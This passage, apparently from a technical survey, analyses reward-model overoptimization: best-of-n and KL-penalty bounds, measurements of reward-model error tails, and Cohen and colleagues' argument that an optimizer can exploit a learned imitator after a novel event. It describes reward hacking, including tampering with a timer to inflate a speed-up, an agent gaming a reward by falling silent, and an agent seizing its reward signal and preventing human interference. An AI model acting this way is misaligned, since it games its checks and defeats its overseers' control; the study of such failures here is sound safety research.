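Let u be an output's rank, meaning the share of the base that scores lower. Without ties, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base. The chance that all n draws rank below u is uⁿ, so the winner's rank has the density

n·uⁿ⁻¹.

This is also the density ratio, which peaks at n at the top of the ranking. If the error is never negative, the expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times its value under the base distribution.

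To find the KL divergence, we average the logarithm of this ratio over the winner's rank. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence can be smaller when scores are tied. The table applies both results to a catastrophic action with a base probability of one in a billion.

| n | KL (nats) | Highest probability under best-of-n | Highest probability under a KL budget of the same size |
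|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 in a billion | 3.9% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 64 in a billion | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in a million | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 65% |

These limits hold for any error tail and any dependence between error and utility. The number of samples needed also limits the risk in practice, since making an action a million times more likely requires a million draws per decision. Using best-of-n for many decisions still accumulates risk, as with a quantilizer.

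### Why rescaling the scores changes nothing

Cubing every score, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n picks the same output and a quantilizer keeps the same top fraction. If a software fault gives the shellfish stall a rating of 5,000, optimizing with a KL penalty sends the visitor there nearly every time for any β well below 540. Best-of-4 sends the visitor there about 4 times in 10,000, the same rate as if the rating were 5.1.

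Heavy tails matter even though best-of-n ignores the size of scores, because rescaling the scores also changes the error, X = U − V. A designer can compress the scores until the error is light-tailed or even bounded, but the new error depends on utility, so Theorem 6 no longer applies, and the same poor outputs remain at the top. Capping the scores would change the selection only by creating ties at the cap, among which best-of-n would choose at random.

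What matters is the average utility at each rank, Q(u). Gui and colleagues write the average utility under best-of-n as

∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1. With n = 64, the top-scoring sample comes from the top 1% of the base distribution 47% of the time. Under the additive model, heavy-tailed error is one reason Q can fall near the top, and a fall for any other reason has the same effect.

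### The best number of samples

Suppose that the true reward of an output equals its rank, except that the top fraction δ consists of worthless exploits. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) · (1 − δ)ⁿ⁺¹.

| n | Exploits in the top 5% | Exploits in the top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

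The best n is about 1/√δ, which is 4 in the first case and 14 in the second. Making exploits ten times rarer therefore allows only about three times as many samples.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern inference-time reward hacking and the best n the hacking threshold. Its theorem states that for every bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. This claim is too broad, because the average can change direction twice. Suppose outputs are good if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The share of selected outputs that are good rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% around n = 45, and climbs again to 63% at n = 1,000.

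Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot have more turning points as n varies than Q does, so if Q has a single peak, best-of-n has at most one. A designer can safely stop increasing n at the first decline only when this guarantee holds.

Khalaf and colleagues looked for this pattern in real language models. They used 800 prompts, each with 12,600 responses from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and treated the scores of an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true reward. They then trained much smaller proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate AlpacaRM's preferences from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, 25% of the labels were wrong. In some cases the true reward rose with n, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. In others, selecting by proxy score lowered the true reward from the start, so sampling from the base model was best.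 The small proxies and noisy labels probably made failures more common than they would be with a good reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by solving for the point where the average true reward stops increasing. This requires true scores for a sample of outputs, which a designer might get from a stronger but more expensive judge. They also use a rule that picks among the n outputs at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy score. In a synthetic test where the proxy ranked the top 5% of responses backwards, tuning this rule improved true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

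Later evidence suggests that such declines are uncommon with better reward models, at least for small n. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task pairs, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation.

| Reward model, on code generation | Best n | Fall in accuracy from the best n to n = 32 (percentage points) |
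|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

Only Eurus showed a clear rise followed by a fall. For the other three in the table, any selection did harm. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on n using half of the data and tested it on the other half. Across the six failing combinations, the limits raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points. A model's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs was about as good as their measure of the top ranks at predicting where a limit would help. A measure of the tail of the scores alone was a poor predictor, which is a reason for caution about methods such as Best-of-Tails that adapt to the shape of the score distribution.

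In a separate experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy did not clearly decline with any of four reward models when the model was given both question and answer. When one model was given only the answers, its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy fell by 6 points between n = 4 and n = 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format did not reproduce the failure, so the change of format may have caused it.

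Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If scores are normal, the highest of n is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the mean matters most at small n and the spread at large n. When correct answers have the higher mean score but incorrect ones have the larger spread, accuracy rises and then falls. The two maxima cross at about

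n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, it is about 270,000. The formula ignores the share of answers that are correct, so it gives only a rough scale for the turning point.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, using six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. They consider this possible evidence that reward hacking is frequent in practice. They also tested a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone, by fitting two normal distributions and treating the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. With the reward model most prone to hacking, stopping early saved computation. It also improved accuracy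 on the problems where hacking occurred, but not on the others.

The larger pools used by Yano and colleagues can reveal failures that a test with 32 responses per prompt would miss. According to a bound from Gui and colleagues, a flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 outputs can change the average true reward by at most 0.3% of its range at n = 32, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000.

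## Measuring the error tails of real reward models

Whether the heavy-tail theorems matter in practice depends on the errors of real reward models. Most measurements so far suggest that these models' scores are light-tailed. However, the measurements cover only outputs that are fairly common under the sampling distribution, and light-tailed scores do not guarantee light-tailed errors.

### The first measurements

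Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test for such models. The researchers used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each made by having Llama 7B-chat continue five random tokens.

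They judged the tails partly from quantile plots, which plot the sorted scores against the values that a reference distribution would give at the same ranks. If the scores follow the reference distribution, the points lie on a straight line. With an exponential reference, the points curve upwards if the scores are heavy-tailed and downwards if their tail is lighter than exponential.

| Reward model and texts | Normal plot | Exponential plot | Hill estimator |
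|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, random tokens | Roughly straight | Not reported | Not reported |
| Starling, random tokens | Heavier than normal | Unclear, with one outlier | About 0.20 for higher scores, unstable for lower ones |
| Starling, Llama's texts | Roughly straight | Bends downwards | Never settles |

Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the results on Llama's texts than to the ambiguous results on random strings, because a chat model is a more realistic base than random tokens. They concluded that Starling is probably light-tailed for the purposes of their theorems.

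### The Hill estimator

If the probability of exceeding t falls like t^(−1/ξ), the number ξ is called the tail index, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The power law x⁻³ has a tail index of 1/3. To estimate ξ, the Hill estimator takes the k largest scores and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next one down:

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ log(X_j/X_(k+1)), for j from 1 to k.

Suppose the five largest scores are 20, 12, 10, 9 and 8, and k is 4. The top four scores divided by the fifth are 2.5, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. The logarithms of these ratios average 0.42, which suggests a tail that falls like t^(−2.4).

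The answer depends on k. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) gives the estimator's variance as roughly ξ²/k, so the estimate is noisy when k is small. In the example, the standard error is 0.21, half the estimate. A larger k reduces the noise but includes ordinary scores that may not follow the power law.

Analysts therefore plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a level stretch. A normal distribution with mean 0 has none, because its estimate keeps falling, from 0.29 for the top 10% of scores to 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. The estimate for Starling's scores of Llama's texts also never levelled off, so it gives no evidence of a power law. The estimate of 0.20 for random tokens would imply a tail like t⁻⁵ if it stayed level further into the tail, but the estimate for a normal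 distribution also passes through 0.20 as it falls.

The estimate also depends on where the scores' zero point is. Adding 100 to all five scores in the example lowers the estimate from 0.42 to 0.04, even though the differences between scores stay the same. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no natural zero, so an estimate of 0.20 is hard to interpret.

A tail index of zero doesn't rule out every heavy tail either. The stretched exponential from the first section has an index of zero, but it is heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to it. The exponential quantile plot is a more direct test of the theorem's condition, and it is the plot with the outlier for Starling on random tokens.

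Some uses of the estimator measure something other than error tails. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies it to scores r between 0 and 1, after converting each score to 1/(1 − r), so the index describes how scores crowd towards the maximum. Scores spread evenly up to 1 would then have a tail index of 1, which is heavy enough for an infinite mean, even though no score can be more than 1 too high.

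### Searching for high-scoring text

Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The highest-scoring string reached only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340.

Consider a policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × (1,339.70 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats.

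Kwa and colleagues report a gain in average score of 0.02571, but their expression for it, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. The reported figure matches 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329), so the base's average score was probably −0.3329 and the printed expression has a sign error.

The gain is tiny in either case. With the same divergence, a quantilizer could keep only the top 1.6 outputs in a million, which would raise the average score by nearly five standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. A string as improbable as this one would need a score of about 130,000 to raise the average by 10 points with a divergence of 0.1 nats.

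This is good evidence against easily found strings with enormous scores, but weaker evidence about overrated responses that Llama might plausibly write. The string averages about 10 nats per token, so Llama gives each token a probability of around one in 24,000. Exploiting a fluent response with the same score would take far less KL divergence, and a search that aims only for a high score does not favor fluent text. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not search every string, so heavier tails remain possible.

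### From the score to the error

These tests measured the score U, but the theorems about true utility depend on the error X. Measuring X would also require knowing the true utility V of each text.

If X and V are independent, a light-tailed score implies that large overestimates are light-tailed. Whenever X exceeds t + a and V is above −a, U exceeds t, so the upper tail of U is at least as heavy as that of X. Without independence, an equally large loss of utility can cancel a large error in the score. In the extreme case V = −X, the score is always zero, however heavy the tail of X is. Kwa and colleagues mention the possibility of a light-tailed score with heavy-tailed components but consider it unusual.

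A heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed score may be less unusual for rare catastrophes, because an extremely harmful response with an ordinary score has an extremely large error, as with the shellfish stall. When the score is light-tailed, no policy can gain a large amount of score at a vanishing KL divergence, since Theorem 2 applies to U as well as to V. But a light-tailed score doesn't limit how harmful the high-scoring outputs are.

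### Sampling limits

If something never happens in n independent samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 16,000 texts, that is one in 5,300. If one response in 100,000 triggers a fault in the reward model, and the resulting scores follow a power law, the overall distribution is heavy-tailed, but a sample of 16,000 would contain no such response 85% of the time. A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of these responses to about 90%.

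Ahn and colleagues estimate that measuring a probability p to within 10% at 95% confidence takes roughly 480/p samples, or 480 million for a one-in-a-million event. Assuming a particular family of distributions for the tail greatly reduces this number. For a normal, exponential or power-law tail with unknown parameters, it grows only with the square of log(1/p). But assuming a normal tail means assuming that the errors are not heavy-tailed, which is what the measurement is supposed to determine.

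Extreme value theory offers a weaker assumption. For many distributions, the excess over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. The tail is a power law if ξ is positive and has an upper limit if ξ is negative. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes an exponential. Because it uses only the excess over u, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, unlike with the Hill estimator.

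Ahn and colleagues found that this method often fails to beat simple counting. Even when the data exactly followed a generalized Pareto distribution, a widely used fitting procedure needed more samples than counting did to estimate probabilities of around one in a million or higher.

They also warn that 95% confidence may be too low for catastrophic risks. If the analyst assumes the worst whenever the estimate fails, the 5% chance of failure outweighs a one-in-a-million event. Their bound for counting requires only about four times as many samples to reduce the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million.

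Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that a tail index can easily mislead in language-model data. Zhou scored the toxicity of text from four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and checked whether apparent differences in tail index survived tests specified before the main runs.

| Source of error | Initial result | Result after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Adding noise to one model's inputs changes ξ by 0.28, with 2,000 prompts | A change of 0.009, with 30,000 prompts |
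| A ceiling on the scores | ξ from 0.91 to 1.21, apparently very heavy | ξ from −0.18 to 0.00, after converting probabilities to log-odds and using only the top 1% |
| Choice of threshold | Two models differ by 0.14 at one threshold | No pair of models passes at the other four thresholds |

A standard goodness-of-fit test did not detect the error caused by the small sample. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ with 80% power requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each group. With a threshold at the top 5%, that means about 31,400 prompts.

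The top 1% of Llama's 16,000 texts contains 160 scores, so the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√160. For a tail like t⁻⁶, the tail index ξ is 0.17 and the standard error of its estimate is 0.09, so a typical sample of this size could not reliably distinguish it from an exponential tail. But Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every heavy tail with a finite mean, including t⁻⁶.

Kwa and colleagues reported light tails, which Zhou considers consistent with the corrected toxicity results. Zhou notes that the ceiling problem does not apply to Kwa and colleagues' scores, which are unbounded. Zhou's results come from a toxicity classifier and a measure of text probability, not reward models, and use a single set of prompts. They show more clearly how a false heavy tail can arise than how to detect a real one.

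### Newer reward models

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines a newer model than Starling and the Pythia-based model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on competition mathematics. In nine sets of scores, the full distributions were skewed or had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of each set well. This agrees with the earlier finding of light tails. However, the top 20% of a normal distribution begins less than one standard deviation above the mean, so a good fit there is weak evidence about outputs with a probability of one in a million.

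Problems with checkable answers allow a more direct measurement of error. Every incorrect answer has the same true value, so differences among the scores of incorrect answers are differences in error. In the six reward models that Yano and colleagues studied, all highly ranked on RewardBench 2, the error was often more spread out for incorrect answers than for correct ones, with one Skywork model as the main exception. In many of these models, then, the error depends on whether the answer is correct, so theorems that assume error is independent of true value do not apply to them.

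A heavy tail in the pooled scores of correct and incorrect answers could even be harmless. Yano and colleagues' theory predicts that best-of-n will keep improving if correct answers have the heavier upper tail. The pooled scores alone would not show whether correct or incorrect answers produced the tail.

Gui and colleagues examined the incorrect programs that received top scores on a coding task. The released examples were polished rather than malformed, so a filter for gibberish would probably miss them. They also warn that a minority of cases with a bad tail can determine what ranks highest, which makes it risky to assume that a limit on n that is safe for one task is safe for another.

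Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested their proposal to label outputs that an optimized model might favour. To choose these outputs, they start with a model optimized against an uncorrected automated judge and give extra weight to its less likely outputs. The tests used clinical note writing and a controlled task involving sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge with labels on base-model outputs, but decreased when they used labels on the outputs chosen by their method. A similar sample would be better for measuring reward-model error than one drawn from the base distribution alone.

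### Why true reward fell anyway

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judgement and optimized language models against imperfect proxies. Too much optimization lowered the gold score. For reinforcement learning, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for the gold score as

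R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β). The gain therefore disappears when the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If α/β is 3, the gold score peaks at 55 nats and returns to its starting level at 403 nats.

The formula is a fit to data, so it may not hold everywhere. Near zero divergence, it rises faster than Theorem 2 allows when the gold score is normally distributed.

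Independent, light-tailed error does not predict the fall. If V and X are independent and normal, the average of V under the KL-penalized optimum rises in proportion to d. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and utility, but in a footnote they offer two other possible explanations. Better search methods might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors even though open ones do not.

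Dependence has the most direct support because Yano and colleagues measured it in real reward models. Their theory showed that dependence can make true reward rise and then fall even when all the tails are normal. This result is for best-of-n, but Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold scores were related similarly in best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Because best-of-n ignores the size of scores, the similarity suggests that a few enormous scores were not the main cause.

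The errors behind the fall may also be fairly common. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect policy-gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models. Let Δ be the largest error on those outputs, B the largest size of the features that describe an output, and T the training time. Training on the proxy and on the true reward then gives policies within ε of each other in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, if the initial probability of the affected outputs is at most

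2ε/(Δ · exp(10B²T)).

When B, Δ and T are 1 and ε is 1%, the limit is about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers it to about four in 100 billion. The theorem covers a simplified policy with exact gradients and rewards between −1 and 1, so it gives no assurance about unbounded scores or very long training.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on human preferences without one, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that the same formula fits their results well. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. These experiments had no explicit proxy score whose tail could be measured.

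*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the result to other models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and held for both best-of-n and policies that reweight the base by the score. However, the good fit does not identify the cause, because dependence and heavy tails could produce similar curves over a limited range.

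The KL penalty gave little protection in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger language models gained less from optimization but showed about the same amount of overoptimization. Reinforcement learning took more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize the proxy. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or needlessly strict for another.

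### Scores with no upper limit

Scores can also come from sources other than reward models. A trading agent might receive its profit as a reward, and Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed. An agent asked to make a program faster might be rewarded by the measured speed-up, which is the old running time divided by the new one. That ratio has no upper limit because the new measured time can approach zero.

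For example, suppose a program takes 10 seconds and honest improvements make it two to five times faster. If the agent tampers with the timer so it records one microsecond, the recorded speed-up is a factor of 10 million. The table compares this with a reward of 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, assuming the base produces the exploit with probability one in a billion. It applies the earlier condition under which a single overrated response takes over the KL-penalized optimum.

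| Reward | Score of the exploit | Exploit takes over when |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed-up | 10,000,000 | β is below about 480,000 |
| Pass or fail, with no honest passes | 1 | β is below about 0.048 |
| Pass or fail, with honest passes half the time | 1 | Never: it becomes at most twice as likely |

A pass-or-fail reward can be too high by at most 1, but its errors may be common. Shang and colleagues point out that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are inherently incomplete. A false pass looks the same as a real one in the reward record, whereas a 10-million-fold speed-up is an obvious sign that something is wrong.

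Reward hacking often reaches very high scores, which a reply in the online discussion *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* cites as a sign of heavy-tailed error, but these scores are hard to interpret. In one of Kwa and colleagues' training runs, the proxy score passed one billion, but only because they had added an artificial heavy-tailed error. A single extreme score shows that the score can go that high. Estimating the tail also requires knowing how often the base policy produces such scores, and training logs cannot show this directly because optimization has already made the exploit more common.

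## When the base distribution is a learned imitation

A KL budget or a quantilizer keeps an agent close to its base distribution, so the protection is only as good as the base. Designers would like the base to match how trusted people act, but they can't write down the probability that a person would take each possible action. Instead, they train a model to imitate records of what people did and use that model as the base. Cohen and colleagues (2024; published at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025) argue that this can undo the protection. They reason that in an unfamiliar situation, a cautious imitator must give some probability even to an action the people would never take, and an optimizer can amplify that probability.

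### Close to the imitation, infinitely far from the person

Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and a model trained to imitate that person presses it with probability 0.1%. Call the person's distribution τ, the imitator's β and the optimized policy's π, and let π copy the imitator exactly. Then

KL(π‖β) = 0,

KL(τ‖β) = −log 0.999 ≈ 0.001,

KL(π‖τ) = ∞,

because π sometimes does what τ never does. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality: if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are at most two miles apart. This example, which follows Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1, shows that KL divergence has no such property. A better imitator might press the button once in a billion times, but KL(π‖τ) would still be infinite.

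Standard training makes KL(τ‖β) small. That divergence averages over the person's own actions, so it barely changes when β gives a small probability to something the person never does. The KL budget then limits KL(π‖β), while safety depends on KL(π‖τ). Most theoretical work also studies KL(τ‖β). *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) cites an earlier bound on KL(τ‖β) and adds one on KL(β‖τ). But its derivation mixes the observed frequencies with a fixed smoothing distribution, whose divergence from the expert must be finite. The new bound therefore doesn't apply when the expert never takes an action that the smoothing distribution allows, as with the button.

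### A predictor that changes after a new event

Theorem 1 explains why even an ideal imitator would leave such actions possible. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every program that could predict the record and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start with more weight. It then reweights the programs by how well they have predicted so far and averages their predictions.

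Suppose an imitator is trained on one person's answers to 10,000 emails, none of them on 29 February. One program, ν, predicts this person well, and another, ν′, matches ν until the first email on a 29 February and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both predict the 10,000 answers equally well, so the data don't change their relative weight. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, ν′ has about a millionth of the weight of ν. On 29 February, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of about one in a million, and an optimizer can adopt it with certainty at a KL divergence of 13.9 nats from the imitator.

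In the general theorem, E is any event that has not yet happened and U is a utility function between 0 and 1 over the agent's whole life. The target v is any value below the highest utility the agent could expect. K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and ξ is the imitator. The proof runs as follows:

1. Write a program π* that searches for a policy with expected utility above v and follows it.
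2. For every predictor ν, build a ν′ that runs ν until E happens and π* afterwards.
3. The extra code takes at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d bits. Here ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the search routine and a few conditional statements. The prior weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
4. Until E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights does not change.
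5. This holds for every ν, so when E happens the modified predictors together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator then gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under π*.

The density ratio between π* and the imitator is thus at most 2^Δ, which gives

KL(π*‖ξ) ≤ Δ log 2 nats.

The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, so its bound is about twice as large as the proof requires. The term K(v·ξ(h)) appears because the search program needs the number v·ξ(h) to determine when to stop. Since v is free, we can often choose it to make this product a simple number.

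Neither the trusted people's behaviour nor the length of the agent's life appears in the bound. A policy can copy the imitator without using any of its budget until something simple and new happens, then use the whole budget to switch to optimizing freely. The theorem is also stronger in one respect than Kwa and colleagues' corollary, which shows only that bad policies exist near the base. Since π* is within the budget, the best policy within the budget must have expected utility of at least v.

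The size of Δ is much less clear, because program lengths depend on the programming language. If the extra code took 100 characters of 8 bits each, the bound would be 555 nats, far more than most designers would allow for a single response. This is only an upper bound, though, and the switch might take far fewer nats with a real imitator.

Quantilizers have a milder form of the problem because they cap every density ratio. Taylor's bound of k/q still holds, but k is now the imitator's average hidden cost, which may be well above zero even if the person's is zero.

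### Why more training data helps so slowly

More data would normally make an imitator more accurate and allow a looser budget. In Theorem 1, more data helps only because the simple events have already occurred, so the next new event takes a longer program to describe. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

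The proof relies on the fact that reaching step T is always a new event, and one that is simple to describe if T is a simple number. Suppose a policy waits until the next power of two to switch its behavior. After t steps, specifying the exponent takes about log₂ log₂ t bits, so squaring the amount of experience adds about one bit. Going from a billion steps to a billion billion would add only about 0.7 nats to the KL divergence that the switch requires.

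The even slower growth in the proposition comes from numbers such as 10^(10^10), which are short to write but too large for any agent to count to in its lifetime. For real lifetimes, the power-of-two calculation is a better guide. Cohen and colleagues offer a more familiar comparison, between the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of your life and the simplest one in your second month. They also point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

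### The Mixtral experiment

The teacher-and-student conversations described earlier tested whether a real imitator also allows simple behaviour with only a small KL penalty. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without fine-tuning, served as the base for the teacher's policy and generated the student's lines. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and shorter exchanges allowed more rewards per conversation.

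Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy that took a KL budget for the whole conversation as an input, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward.

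The agent with 20 nats fell silent and also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies. The agent with 10 nats had too small a budget to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of that budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | More optimized agent judged better | More optimized agent judged more complex or unpredictable |
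|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues describe the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad", and think it shows a gap between the imitator and its source. A behaviour that uses 10 nats of KL divergence has a probability of roughly one in 22,000 under the base model. They find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in one in 22,000 real teaching conversations.

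That estimate rests on intuition, since nobody can measure the true frequency. Text from the web probably includes blank templates and broken transcripts, and Mixtral may have learned their frequency quite accurately. The data would then explain the fault without an overcautious imitator. The experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the theorem, near-optimal behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it, whereas in the experiment silence was simple regardless of its reward, which happened to be high.

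### Imitators that are too confident

Real imitators do not search over all programs, and some err in the opposite direction. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks to demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. Each network predicted a normal distribution over actions. The predicted spread collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown.

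The KL penalty against such a base includes the term

(μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²),

where μ and μ₀ are the mean actions of the agent and the imitator and σ₀ is the imitator's standard deviation. If the means differ by 1, this term is 50 nats at σ₀ = 0.1 and 5,000 nats at σ₀ = 0.01. The penalty then holds the agent very tightly in unfamiliar states, but to an action that the imitator picked on almost no evidence. Training became slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with Gaussian processes, a type of model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and their agents then learned much better.

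Robotics researchers thus have a practical reason to want imitators that give some probability to a wide range of actions. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) study how to prepare an imitator for later reinforcement learning. An imitator that copies the action frequencies in the demonstrations gives zero probability to any action missing from them. The researchers construct tasks in which, with too few demonstrations, this often rules out an action that the agent needs to match the demonstrator. Their method samples from the posterior distribution over what the demonstrator might do, so it tries a wider range of actions where data are scarce. On simulated and real robots, it made later reinforcement learning more effective without making the initial policy worse.

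Cohen and colleagues warn about this wider range because it also lets the optimizer choose actions the demonstrator would never take. Language models are similarly broad to some extent, since their usual output layer gives every token a positive probability. However, a language model is not guaranteed to spread its probability more widely when it has less relevant training data.

### Lifetime budgets and near-maximal reward

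The theorem uses the total KL divergence over the agent's lifetime, whereas developers usually control it per token or per response. If a model starts each conversation with no memory of the others, the switch adds KL divergence every time it happens. In the email example, a limit of 1 nat per conversation would allow the 13.9-nat switch in about 9% of conversations. A per-token limit is far weaker for an agent with one long, continuous history, because that agent needs to make the switch only once.

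Practice also varies more than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They describe all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a predictive base. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says best practices differ when the rewards come from checkable answers.

The theorem guarantees only high utility, so concluding that the agent is dangerous requires a further assumption that near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the real world to maximize the sum of its future rewards. It might do best by seizing control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. They call it fairly plausible that only such unsafe strategies could secure near-maximal reward permanently. For a bounded task such as proving a given mathematical statement, an honest proof can earn full reward, so the case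 that the agent is dangerous is much weaker. The agent must also be clever enough to find the dangerous strategy.

A commenter in the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the KL penalty acts mainly on sentences and hardly at all on long-term plans. If so, a model could write pages of fluent prose that end in blatant reward hacking. In a discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, a reader compared the Mixtral result to adversarial images, where a tiny change to a picture fools a classifier. The reader wondered whether a penalty that also covered high-level summaries would help, but had not tested it.

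### Why total variation distance does worse

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Unlike KL divergence, it obeys the triangle inequality, so a policy close to an accurate imitator is also close to the person being imitated. But Cohen and colleagues show that it is a worse choice than KL divergence, even when the base is the trusted person and not an imitation.

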